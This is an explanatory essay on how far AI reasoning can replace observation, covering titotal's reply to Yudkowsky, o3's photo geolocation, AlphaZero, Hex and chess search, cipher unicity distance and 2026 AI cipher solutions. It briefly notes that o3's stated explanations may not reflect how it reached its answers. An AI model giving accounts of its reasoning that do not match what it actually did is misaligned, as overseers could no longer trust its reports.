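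Nobody can build the ideal reasoner, Solomonoff induction, because it would have to try every possible program. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible programs just 64 bytes long, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Solomonoff induction sets an upper limit on what a mind could learn from data, but it doesn't establish how close a real machine could come. Yudkowsky would bet that even a superintelligence would fall far short of that limit, though not at extreme odds.

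### What three frames contain

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, replied in 2023 with an essay called *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* It grants Yudkowsky quite a lot. The laws of physics are not very complicated to write down, and a first picture rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. With two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly, a reasoner could notice that points near the middle have moved more than points near the edge, and that some markings have vanished on one side while new ones have appeared on the other. It could conclude that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third picture allows it to think about acceleration.

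Suppose three video frames show a falling apple, the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and the apple is at rest in the first. It falls 5.4 mm by the second frame and another 16.3 mm by the third, so it falls 10.9 mm farther in the second interval than in the first. That difference is the only information the fall gives about acceleration. The reasoner cannot tell whether the acceleration is constant, because it would need a fourth frame to get a second difference to compare. It also doesn't know how long a millimetre or a second is, unless something else in the frames gives it the scale.

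Several laws predict the same number. titotal suggests that the ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship.

| Explanation | Extra fall in the second interval | What would help to tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A constant downward force on everything | 10.9 mm | The same acceleration at every height |
| A camera on an accelerating spaceship | 10.9 mm | A look outside |
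| Newton's gravity | 10.9 mm | A pull about 0.3% weaker at the top of Everest |
| General relativity | 10.9 mm | Mercury's orbit, or starlight passing close to the Sun |

The likelihood ratio between any two of these rows is practically 1, so after three frames the reasoner should rank them just as it did before it saw the apple, with the shorter laws first because of the simplicity prior. The predictions of general relativity differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion near the ground, which is less than the width of an atom over the 2 cm that the apple falls.

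titotal also argues that a webcam video of two falling apples would look like evidence against Newton. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but the apples fall side by side and do not visibly move together. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. After ten seconds with nothing else acting on it, each apple would have moved about 1.3 nanometres towards the other. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because the essay leaves out the division by mass.) If each pixel covers a millimetre, this movement is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the gravitational force between the apples, and the apples also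 change the way air flows around them. Averaging over huge numbers of videos would not solve the problem if the air tended to push the apples together.

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s. He needed equipment built for the purpose, including lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

A reasoner could suppose that the apple is falling towards a huge mass outside the picture. That mass would have to be about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view, with its centre millions of times as far away. titotal thinks a preference for simple explanations counts heavily against this. This argument is weaker than the others, because the simplicity prior penalizes long descriptions rather than large quantities, and "a very big ball below the camera" is a short description. Anyone who has thought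 of masses attracting each other might also soon think of planets.

The blade of grass does not help much, because how far it bends depends on its weight and stiffness. The picture shows neither, so a heavy, stiff blade can look the same as a light, floppy one. More frames soon stop helping too, since the twenty-first is almost entirely predictable from the first twenty. titotal compares this to taking photos in a dark room with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a toy one.

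titotal opens the essay with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and invites readers to consider how a superintelligence could derive general relativity from them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both pictures are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have correctly deduced either law from how it moved objects.

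### Answers to titotal

One could object that titotal disputes a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal takes the passage to mean that a superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames of a falling apple, and Einstein's a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky wrote only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. titotal acknowledges other readings but thinks they make the claim uninteresting, because even a monkey at a typewriter could produce the right equations, and what matters is whether a reasoner knows enough to use them.

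The strength of the weaker claim depends on what "under consideration" means. On the loosest reading, the claim is true but the apple contributes nothing, because Solomonoff's reasoner considers every computable law before it sees any evidence. Yudkowsky himself set a much stricter standard in an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*. Just singling out the right theory from 100 million possibilities takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that a wrong theory passes one time in a million would still leave about 100 candidates. By this standard, the frames have to provide evidence that favours general relativity over its rivals, and they provide almost none.

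Some readers defended the passage by arguing that general relativity may be the simpler theory. Its central equation fits on one short line, and a mind that had spent ages exploring geometry might find curved space as natural as people find flat space. They added that it doesn't matter if Newton's law is easier to simulate, because Solomonoff's prior depends on a program's length, not its running time. The argument is reasonable for someone who already knows how light and electromagnetism behave, as Einstein did, but general relativity grew out of that knowledge, and three pictures of an apple don't provide it. One reader who argued for the theory's simplicity declined to defend the three-frame claim.

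Others pointed out that a real photo contains much more than the apple's path, such as shadows, reflections in drops of water and coloured fringes from the lens. A reasoner might work out the physics of light from these, and then relativity. This would be difficult, because a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and nobody can reconstruct a full spectrum from those. Still, titotal's calculations about falling objects don't rule it out.

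One of the rivals titotal lists, the accelerating spaceship, also offers a better argument for Yudkowsky. Einstein started from the fact that someone in a closed room cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration, so a reasoner that took the spaceship seriously would already have one of the main ideas behind general relativity, though it would still be a long way from the equations.

titotal is right that three frames give a reasoner no good grounds for believing in general relativity, or even for ranking it near the top. But Yudkowsky's broader point doesn't depend on the apple. People may waste most of the evidence they have, even if those particular frames contain very little evidence about gravity.

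The best historical case for this broader point is Einstein's own work. In *Einstein's Speed*, the post before the alien story, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein found general relativity with almost no new data, by asking what the known laws of physics had in common and working out what a law of gravity of the same kind would be like. Other physicists might have needed decades of measurements, correcting Newton's theory each time, to reach the same equations. Yudkowsky calls this using existing data more effectively, and doesn't claim that Einstein did without data. Einstein had Maxwell's equations, which summed up many experiments with electricity and magnetism, and centuries of tests showing that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate.

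Even Einstein, one of the best armchair reasoners in history, checked his work against observation along the way, so Yudkowsky's account of him is a little too neat. Yudkowsky writes that Einstein avoided any mistake that would have needed more evidence to correct, and that, as far as he knows, Einstein used the odd motion of Mercury's orbit only at the end, as a check. But Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had calculated Mercury's orbit in 1913 with an earlier version of the theory, and their result accounted for less than half of the unexplained motion. Einstein later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. Yudkowsky also warns that people tend to remember those whose daring guesses turned out to be right.

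### The chimp and the helicopter

Yudkowsky's argument is about how much a mind can learn, while Alexander's chimp comparison, in the Astral Codex Ten post about o3, is about how hard it is to predict what a smarter mind can do. A chimp in a tree might feel safe from people because it could never foresee arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. If superintelligence is as far above people as people are above chimps, a person who lists things a superintelligence cannot do may be making the same mistake.

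Alexander also gives the sceptics' reply that the step from chimp to human may have been a one-time gain, because people can imagine things they cannot build. A starship would amaze everyone, but nobody would find it incomprehensible. Perhaps nothing remains that people could not even imagine, only many things like starships that someone might or might not build.

Watching o3 name places from photos of rocks and empty plains made Alexander feel like the chimp. He was somewhat calmer by the end of the post, because o3 seemed to use cues people can understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of sky and water, and failed on pictures that seemed truly impossible. This impression rests partly on o3's explanations, which may not describe how it got its answers. Alexander also wondered whether he was really seeing things more clearly, or whether any feat looks like "simple pattern-matching"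 once it has happened.

Readers then told Alexander about Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr player famous for identifying places within seconds, sometimes from pictures of nothing but blue sky. In *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, Alexander allows that someone may have selected only the lucky guesses. But if the skill is real, he thinks Rainbolt is as far beyond ordinary people as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimp, and that anyone surprised to see this in a human should expect a superintelligence to surprise them even more.

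Rainbolt is an awkward example for this side. He has an ordinary human brain, and he explains much of his skill by the same sort of memorized details that Patterson uses. If practice can make one person's skill seem as far beyond another person as helicopters are beyond chimps, then an astonishing guess is poor evidence of greater intelligence. People 20,000 years ago had roughly the same brains as people today but could not have built a helicopter, because nobody had yet done the work on metals, fuels and airflow. Chimps would not have built one even with that work in front of them. Helicopters needed both intelligence and observations, so the comparison with chimps cannot show how much of one could replace the other.

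### Latitude from a shadow

A model could use shadows in a calculation, as in the earlier example of the one-metre post. Wagen (2025) looked into this in *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?* after noticing that o3 could almost always estimate latitude to within a few degrees. For three of his photos, o3 gave ranges of 40–45° north, 25–28° north and 34–36° south, each of which contained the right answer.

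The calculation starts with the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon. If an object of height H casts a shadow of length S on level ground, the elevation is arctan(H/S). The elevation depends on three other angles:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead on that date. It is 23.4° north at the June solstice, zero at the equinoxes and 23.4° south, or −23.4°, at the December solstice. The hour angle is zero at solar noon, when the sun is highest, and changes by 15° an hour.

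At solar noon, cos(hour angle) is 1, and the right-hand side becomes cos(latitude − declination). For a place where the noon sun is in the south, this means

latitude = 90° − elevation + declination

If the shadow is as long as the object, the sun's elevation is 45° and the latitude is 45° plus the declination. That gives about 68° north, in Arctic Norway, at the June solstice and about 22° north, in Cuba, at the December solstice. Choosing between them requires working out the season from something else in the picture. According to Wagen, o3 can often tell the season from the trees and from what people are wearing.

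Even a perfect calculation would supply only a modest part of the answer. A band of latitude 5° wide, centred on 45° north, covers about 3% of the Earth's surface, so placing a photo in it provides about five bits of information. If the season is unknown, the calculation narrows the latitude only to between 22° and 68° north, which covers about 28% of the surface and provides less than two bits. Both are far short of the 16 bits needed to locate a photo to within 25 km. The reasoner also can't work out longitude from a shadow without knowing the exact time on a clock somewhere else.

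Misjudging the ratio of height to shadow by 10% also shifts the estimated latitude by nearly 3°, or about 300 km. The time of day matters more than Wagen suggests. He puts the error from using the noon formula at 1–2° within an hour or two of noon and 7–10° after three hours. At 45° north on an equinox, the full equation gives an error of about 2° after one hour, 7° after two and 15° after three.

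A reasoner can correct for the time of day if it knows which way the shadows point, since they lie exactly north–south at solar noon. Wagen assumes that the photo comes with a compass, as in GeoGuessr. Ordinary photos don't, and without a compass a reasoner cannot easily tell even which hemisphere the photo was taken in.

Wagen tried the method himself on a GeoGuessr street scene. The view was to the east and the shadows pointed north, so he placed the street in the northern hemisphere. From a parked Prius, he guessed that shadows were half as long as the objects casting them, which gives 27° north at an equinox. He subtracted 5° for the time of day and got 22° north, plus or minus 23° for the season. o3's estimate was 12–15° north, and the street was in Phnom Penh, at 11.5° north.

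o3 may have done the same calculation more accurately, or it might equally have recognized a Cambodian street and then given a latitude to match. Wagen says that o3 "can do the math properly" and reports that it solved the full equation by running Python code, but his account of the method came from conversations with an AI model. He also used Piper's long prompt, which contains the noon formula, so o3 did not have to work out or recall the method.

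Someone could test which explanation is right by editing only the shadows in a photo. If o3 was calculating the latitude from the shadows, its estimate should change, but if it recognized the street, it should still answer Cambodia.

Still, a model that can run code can certainly do this calculation, and that would be test-time reasoning in the full sense. This view requires such reasoning to be possible. But o3 did not discover the equation, and even with it, most of the bits of information must come from cues that have no equation.

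### Is learning from data "mere" training?

People who hold this view can accept nearly all of that and still reject the conclusion that o3 only looks things up. They argue that intelligence is the ability to find general laws in many examples, so it makes no sense to credit a model's skill to its training instead of its intelligence.

Alexander defends a version of this view in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He argues that the human brain also learns largely by prediction, in response to critics who often dismiss language models as programs that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly guesses its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. A child learns to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but nobody concludes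 from this that an adult doing arithmetic is only predicting what a teacher would say.

A skill can therefore be very different from the method that produced it. Alexander cites a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The prediction depends on how many characters are already on the line and how many will fit. Claude represents these counts as positions along a spiral in six dimensions and compares them by an operation similar to rotating the spiral. Training on next-token prediction had given Claude a way to count characters, which is more than remembering line endings.

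*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* applies the argument to medicine. Predicting a doctor's notes on patients with an unfamiliar disease is harder than writing them, because the doctor only has to record what happens. A model can improve its predictions somewhat by learning that "cough" and "fever" often occur together, but to become really accurate it has to learn something about how the disease works. It could then make predictions about patients whom no doctor has yet described.

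This is a good reply to anyone who treats training as storage. PlaNet, which has only four bytes per training photo, also supports it. But it doesn't show that intelligence can replace observation. The doctor still had to see the patients, and Claude was trained on an enormous amount of text with line breaks. Researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether models also learn the deeper laws behind their data, such as the laws of motion.

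The reply also changes what the two sides disagree about, because if learning from examples is intelligence, a more intelligent system should need fewer of them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that today's methods need huge amounts of data, but forecasts that superintelligent AI researchers will invent methods that learn a job from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. That would be a very large gain. The forecast is still more modest than the idea in *That Alien Message*, since a person learning a job already has twenty years of experience of the world, while the reasoner at the webcam has seen three frames.

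## The view that training and thinking can replace each other

The third view is that training and thinking can partly replace each other, whereas the first two treat them as rival explanations. A child who has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 gives the same answer as a child who adds up eight sevens, and the only difference is when somebody did the adding. If models work like this, there may be no single answer to whether training or thinking explains a correct guess.

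*Knowledge Reasoning and Superintelligence* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests a way to separate crystallized from fluid intelligence in AI systems. It defines crystallized intelligence as how well a system performs with very little thinking, such as one pass through a neural network, and fluid intelligence as how much the system improves when it uses all the thinking it is capable of. Board games are good for measuring both because researchers can vary training and thinking separately.

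### How AlphaZero turns search into knowledge

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi without using any human games. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the result. The search then tries a few hundred continuations, concentrating on moves with a high p and using v to judge the positions it reaches instead of playing every line to the end. It gives more trials to moves that are turning out well. The share of trials each move receives, called π, is usually a better guide to the best move than p.

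AlphaZero plays against itself using π, records the result z of each game, and adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − the sum over all moves of π × log p

The first part penalizes bad forecasts of the result. The second part is smallest when p matches π, so the network learns to immediately suggest the moves that took the search hundreds of trials to find. The next search starts from these better suggestions and finds even better moves.

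At first the network is random, and the only information comes from the rules, which determine who has won when a game ends. The search can find wins that are a move or two away. Once the network has learned to recognize those positions, the search can find wins from positions a few moves earlier.

Developers of language models use a similar loop. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Developers can also train a smaller model on a stronger model's written reasoning. In early 2025 the LessWrong essay described this loop as less powerful than AlphaZero's, because the feedback is less clear and language models have far more possibilities to search. The feedback is clearest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics.

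A program can also check a model's guesses about where photos were taken, but only if somebody recorded the locations. Practising on photos therefore gives the model new observations, whereas everything in AlphaZero's practice games follows from the rules.

### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training can reduce the search a network needs. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a two-player board game won by the first player to connect their own two sides of the board with their pieces. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and Jones saved copies of the networks at different stages of training. During training, every network searched 64 positions per move. Jones then had the saved copies from the 9 × 9 board play with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

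For every tenfold increase in training, a network needed about 15 times less computing per move to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Suppose a network must search 512 positions to play at some level, and each position takes the same computing to evaluate. Ten times as much training would cut the search to about 34 positions, and a hundred times as much would cut it to two or three. About 200 times as much training would replace the search entirely.

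Training the network more saves compute overall only if it plays enough moves. Suppose the original training used compute T and each search uses s. Ten times as much training uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 × T/s moves. If the original training used as much compute as a million searches, that would be 9.6 million moves.

Jones had expected computing at test time to take far fewer resources than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests as an explanation that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might come up.

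This exchange rate comes from one small game. A program running on a single graphics card can learn to play it perfectly on a 9 × 9 board in less than three hours. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from extra training in two other simple games, Connect Four and Pentago, but does not show that the same exchange rate applies to them.

### Chess with almost no search

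Chess is much harder. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could replace search entirely in chess. They used Stockfish 16, a chess program that relies on search, to score every legal move in every position from 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess. At a twentieth of a second per move, the 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single machine about 24 years to produce. They then trained a network to predict the scores. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

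The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It had 270 million parameters, or one for every 57 scores it was trained on, so it could not simply have stored them. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data.

The network still played worse than Stockfish, the program it learned from. Its Lichess rating against other programs was 2299, while Stockfish reached 2713 with the same twentieth of a second per move. Under the Elo rating system, that gap means the network should score about 8% of the points in a match against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network rated higher against people because they are more likely than programs to resign lost games and less likely to punish its occasional tactical mistakes. Ratings earned against people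 and against programs may also not be comparable.

Some of the failures came from missing information. The network's input was only the current position, so it could not detect when a repeated position was about to make the game a draw. The training data also scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. With no basis for choosing the quicker one, the network could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best moves all had a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed, so the 2895 rating involved a little search.

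In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran among chess programs, search still helped even the best networks:

| Program | Rating of the network alone | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| The 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, a twentieth of a second per move | not tested | 2711 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that works like AlphaZero. Without search, its network played almost as well as AlphaZero did with a search of 400 trials, as one would expect if better training can replace search. The comparison is loose, because the networks also differ in size and design. Adding search still improved Leela by 440 points.

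AlphaZero's strength cannot be divided into 478 points from search and the rest from training, because the same search would play terribly with an untrained network, and the trained network got its knowledge from earlier searches. Similarly, we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width, but we can easily say how much area would disappear if the width were halved. Researchers can likewise measure how much worse a model does with less thinking or less training.

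### Why photos are different from chess

Games are the best case for this view because the rules determine the best move in every position. Stockfish calculated the 15.3 billion scores in the training data and could calculate them again if they were deleted. The 91 million locations that PlaNet trained on were observations, which no amount of computing could recover. The exchange rate between training and thinking in Hex therefore does not apply to photos, because much of what training supplies there is not stored computation.

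Search also works less well outside games. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* notes that it works poorly when there are very many possible actions, when outcomes depend heavily on chance, or when important facts are hidden. Many systems, such as AlphaZero, therefore use a trained network to suggest where to search and to evaluate the results.

A model can also write out a chain of reasoning without searching well. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported no known language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words, even though the rules of chess are surely in every large model's training data.

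### Why a cipher needs 28 letters

Codebreaking makes it easier to see what training and thinking can each contribute, because the evidence is a string of letters that anyone can count. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter. The key lists which letter stands for which. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so finding the right one takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits of information.

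Those bits come from the fact that English is predictable. A letter chosen at random from 26 would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English text carries only about 1.5, because the letters around it give much of it away. The difference of 3.2 bits is called redundancy. Since 2^3.2 is about 9, each extra letter of the message leaves only about one in nine of the wrong keys still producing readable English. After L letters, the expected number of wrong keys left is about

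2^(88.4 − 3.2 × L)

This falls to one when L is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called this length the unicity distance in 1949. The figure is only a rough guide. Short passages of English are less predictable than long ones, which raises the number of letters needed, but a reader does not need the key for letters that never appear in the message, which lowers it.

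The solver needs to know English, because otherwise the output of one key looks as good as the output of any other. The solver also needs a way to find the key. Trying every key, at a billion per second, would take about 13 billion years. But someone who knows which letters and words are common can start with a good guess and improve it a few letters at a time, and a computer can do this in seconds. Knowledge and search can replace each other here, much as they do in chess.

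Neither training nor thinking can make up for a message that is too short. If the whole message is five letters long, with no letter repeated, NORTH and SOUTH fit it equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so more computing cannot help. Knowing something about the war might help, but that would be extra information. A solver who knows the sender's habits well enough to raise the redundancy from 3.2 to 4 bits per letter needs only about 22 letters.

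*ALICE* (Shen and Smith, 2025) shows that training can replace search, within limits. It describes a neural network trained to read an encrypted English quotation and produce the whole solution in one pass, without a search. On texts shorter than 128 characters, the network got 1.18% of characters wrong, while an earlier system that considered up to 100,000 partial solutions at a time got 10.89% wrong.

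ALICE learned to solve ciphers with new keys after training on about 1,500 of the 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so it was not just memorizing them. The researchers looked at its intermediate guesses and found that the early layers seemed to rely on letter frequencies, while the middle layers formed words and the last layers corrected individual letters. So the network had learned a procedure for solving each new cipher, which Millidge had thought would be hard for a network with a fixed number of layers.

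But ALICE often made five or more mistakes on texts shorter than 30 characters, which Shen and Smith attribute to the unicity distance. By about 75 characters, more than 90% of its solutions had at most one mistake. The 30-character figure only roughly matches Shannon's 28 letters, because ALICE's texts kept their spaces and punctuation, which count towards the length and show where each word begins and ends.

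### The old ciphers AI solved in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The news agency AFP described one of these solutions in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026). Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, and needed to learn very little about codebreaking to do it. The model took six hours to decipher the letter, which had about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters and gave the positions of French and allied troops.

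The AI had only a single blurry reproduction of the letter from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). It had to make out the handwritten marks as well as break the code. Two dozen lines are a lot of evidence for a codebreaker, though they are little by everyday standards. Church put Shannon's argument in everyday language in Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, saying there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing text that was coherent and fitted the history.

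The letter had been available for decades. Church told AFP that historians have more important problems to solve and that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". A commenter under *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) gave nearly the opposite explanation of another solution, crediting Claude with noticing a pattern that people had missed rather than with brute-force computation. Both explanations could be right, because a good guess about the pattern leaves less to search.

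The clearest case is a German army message from July 1941 that every attempt since 2005 had failed to break. Weierud (2026) reports in *The MVUEH Break* that Carter Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could break any of the unsolved Enigma messages on a website. The model chose an 82-letter message and suspected that it was related to another message from the same day that had been solved in 2017. It guessed that both contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row. It then wrote software to simulate the Enigma machine and search for settings that would produce those words. Leffer reports in *MVUEH* that the work took two days and that the key explains all 82 letters and the message's separate header.

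An Enigma key of this kind has about 76 bits, counting the choice of wheels, their settings and the plugboard. If German military messages are about as redundant as English, Shannon's formula gives a unicity distance of about 24 letters, so 82 letters contained more than enough information to identify the key. People had also known the solution of the related message for nine years, but no search had succeeded. Errors in the copied text and an unusual movement of one wheel had made the search harder. This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, because people had sufficient evidence and had failed to use it.

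But other messages may not contain enough information. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages* suggests some of its unsolved messages were probably too short to break. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help a model solve them.

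There is a general theorem behind this limit, called the data processing inequality. Let x be the evidence, D everything a model learned in training, z the right answer and a the answer the model gives. Then

I(z; a) ≤ I(z; x, D)

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. However long the model thinks, its answer cannot contain more information about the truth than the evidence and the training did together. Computing can replace a calculation that someone did earlier and stored, because the result was already implied by what the model had. It cannot supply a fact that is in neither the evidence nor the training. The theorem doesn't say how close today's models are to the limit, and the Enigma message shows that people can be a long way below it.

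A system that can search an archive can gather more evidence than it started with, but only by making new observations. Tomokiyo's list used to include an encrypted paragraph in a 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) says the paragraph may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov worked out the cipher by finding another letter, from 1578, with the solution written in the margin.

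## Whether longer thinking improves the guess, and whether the stated reasons produce it

If a model works out part of its answer after it sees a photo, more time to think should improve the answer. In Hex, longer searches reliably found better moves. Nobody seems to have measured a similar rate of improvement for photos, but several groups have varied how much a model thinks about the same pictures. The gains were mostly small, and the larger ones came when the model could also look things up.

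### More effort on the same photos

OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting (usually low, medium or high) that changes how long they think before answering. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied this setting as part of EarthWhere, a test of 13 models. In half of the test, the models saw 500 street panoramas and chose between four countries for each, most of them neighbours. The researchers had first used two smaller models to remove scenes that gave the country away, such as those with a national flag.

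On these panoramas, o3 scored 1.3% higher at high effort than at medium, while GPT-5 scored 1.5% lower with web search and 2.5% lower without it. With 500 photos, each difference is about a dozen photos at most and could easily be chance. Qian and colleagues concluded that extra thinking does little when a picture shows only enough to recognize a country.

The other, harder half has 310 photos from videos in which people explain step by step how they found a place. The model has to give coordinates or name the place, often down to the street. A named answer earns credit for each level it gets right, starting from the top, until its first mistake. A model that gets the province and city right but the county wrong scores two out of five, or 40%. Most of the photos that required a named answer came from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, and the models did far worse on Bilibili photos than on YouTube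 ones.

Qian and colleagues reported that raising reasoning effort from low to medium increased the average score by 14.0% on the Bilibili photos, from 21.4 to 24.4, and by 5.9% on the YouTube photos, from 74.2 to 78.6. They found no further improvement at high effort.

The second of these gains is probably a mistake. Only 26 YouTube photos had named answers, so a single photo is worth almost four points. The score that the main text gives GPT-5 at medium effort with web search, 83.1, appears in the paper's appendix as its score without web search. The appendix gives 69.9 with it, and with that figure the gain disappears. The appendix also has results with web search turned off, which are more useful for judging the effect of thinking alone:

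| Photos | Web search | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilibili, about 141 | On | 21.4 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| Bilibili, about 141 | Off | 23.8 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| YouTube, about 26 | On | 74.2 | 74.2 | 77.7 |
| YouTube, about 26 | Off | 74.6 | 74.1 | 73.3 |

These are averages across o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Without web search, the average fell slightly at every step on both sets of photos. The falls are too small to show that longer thinking hurts, but they give no sign that it helps. With web search, a model that thinks for longer also has time for more searches, so any remaining gain may come from extra observations.

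A model can consider the right answer during extra thinking and then reject it. One EarthWhere photo shows the Chinese city of Dalian from an aeroplane. GLM-4.5V, a model with downloadable weights, considered Dalian in its written reasoning, dismissed it because "Dalian's coastline is different", and answered Xiamen. A model that reasons at length could also become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice, for example if it lists dry grass and a pale sky as independent clues.

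*Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models invent more details and guess less accurately when they reason to the same depth about every photo. Its system learned to think longer about some photos than others, which reduced the invented details and made the guesses more accurate. An average over all photos could therefore hide a benefit on the few where longer thinking helps.

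### Turning the thinking off

Low effort still includes some thinking, so a cleaner test would compare a model with thinking on and off. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) did this for nine models, though with spatial questions about videos rather than questions about where a photo was taken. Thinking raised scores by an average of 3.9 points on questions that required combining several frames, and eight of the nine models improved. On questions about the current view, scores fell by an average of one point. If locating a photo mostly means recognizing what is in view, this is roughly what one would expect from EarthWhere.

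For photos, the closest test is in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (2026), where Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues gave nine models private photos that had never been online and compared four prompts. One prompt asked only for the location. Another made the model write out six steps, from describing the scene to narrowing down the country. A third made it alternate between observations and inferences. The last asked only for the location but added "Let's think step by step."

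On average, the nine models got the exact place right 40% of the time with the plain question, 38% when asked to write out six steps, and 36% with the alternating prompt. They did best, at 43%, when the prompt mentioned thinking but allowed only an answer. Di Gisi and colleagues took this to mean that reasoning helps as long as the model doesn't write it out, because writing it out adds errors.

That explanation doesn't fit all of the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite improved from 41% to 51% with the last prompt, but it does not think privately before it answers. If it wrote only a place name, it had almost no extra computation, so the improvement probably came from the wording or from chance. The paper describes 100 photos, but nearly all of its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 41. If only 41 photos were scored, the improvement was four photos. The two strongest models, Gemini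 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, think privately whatever the prompt. Their results barely changed, which shows that asking for written steps added little to the thinking they already did.

Results are similar when different models are compared. *ERGeoBench* (2026) scored GPT-4o, which has no extended thinking, at 62.0 on locating single views, against 64.1 for GPT-5 and 65.6 for the older reasoning model o1. With a full panorama, the three scored within about a point of each other.

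Training a model to reason about photos seems to improve its guesses about where they were taken. In *Recognition through Reasoning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with a small open model that named the right city for 37% of their test photos. They trained it to write out its reasoning, rewarding it for correct places and for mentioning things that were in the picture, and its accuracy rose to 53%. But the training also used 33,000 photos with known locations, so the improvement comes from both practice at reasoning and new information about places. GeoCLIP, an image-matching program that writes no reasoning, also scored 53% on this test, though it had trained on some of the test photos.

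Li and colleagues also describe a limit that more reasoning would not remove. Many European cities have Mediterranean-style buildings, EU flags and signs in English, so a model that reasons correctly from those cues can identify the region but not the city. To identify the city, it needs a more specific memory or another source of information.

No published test seems to compare the same model's authorship guesses with thinking on and off. Piper told Claude in one prompt that more reasoning would dramatically improve its performance, but did not publish a comparison. The reader whose saved preferences listed other writers tried both settings and kept getting names from the list, so thinking evidently did not help Claude notice that it was relying on a bad prior.

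### Why newer models did worse than o3

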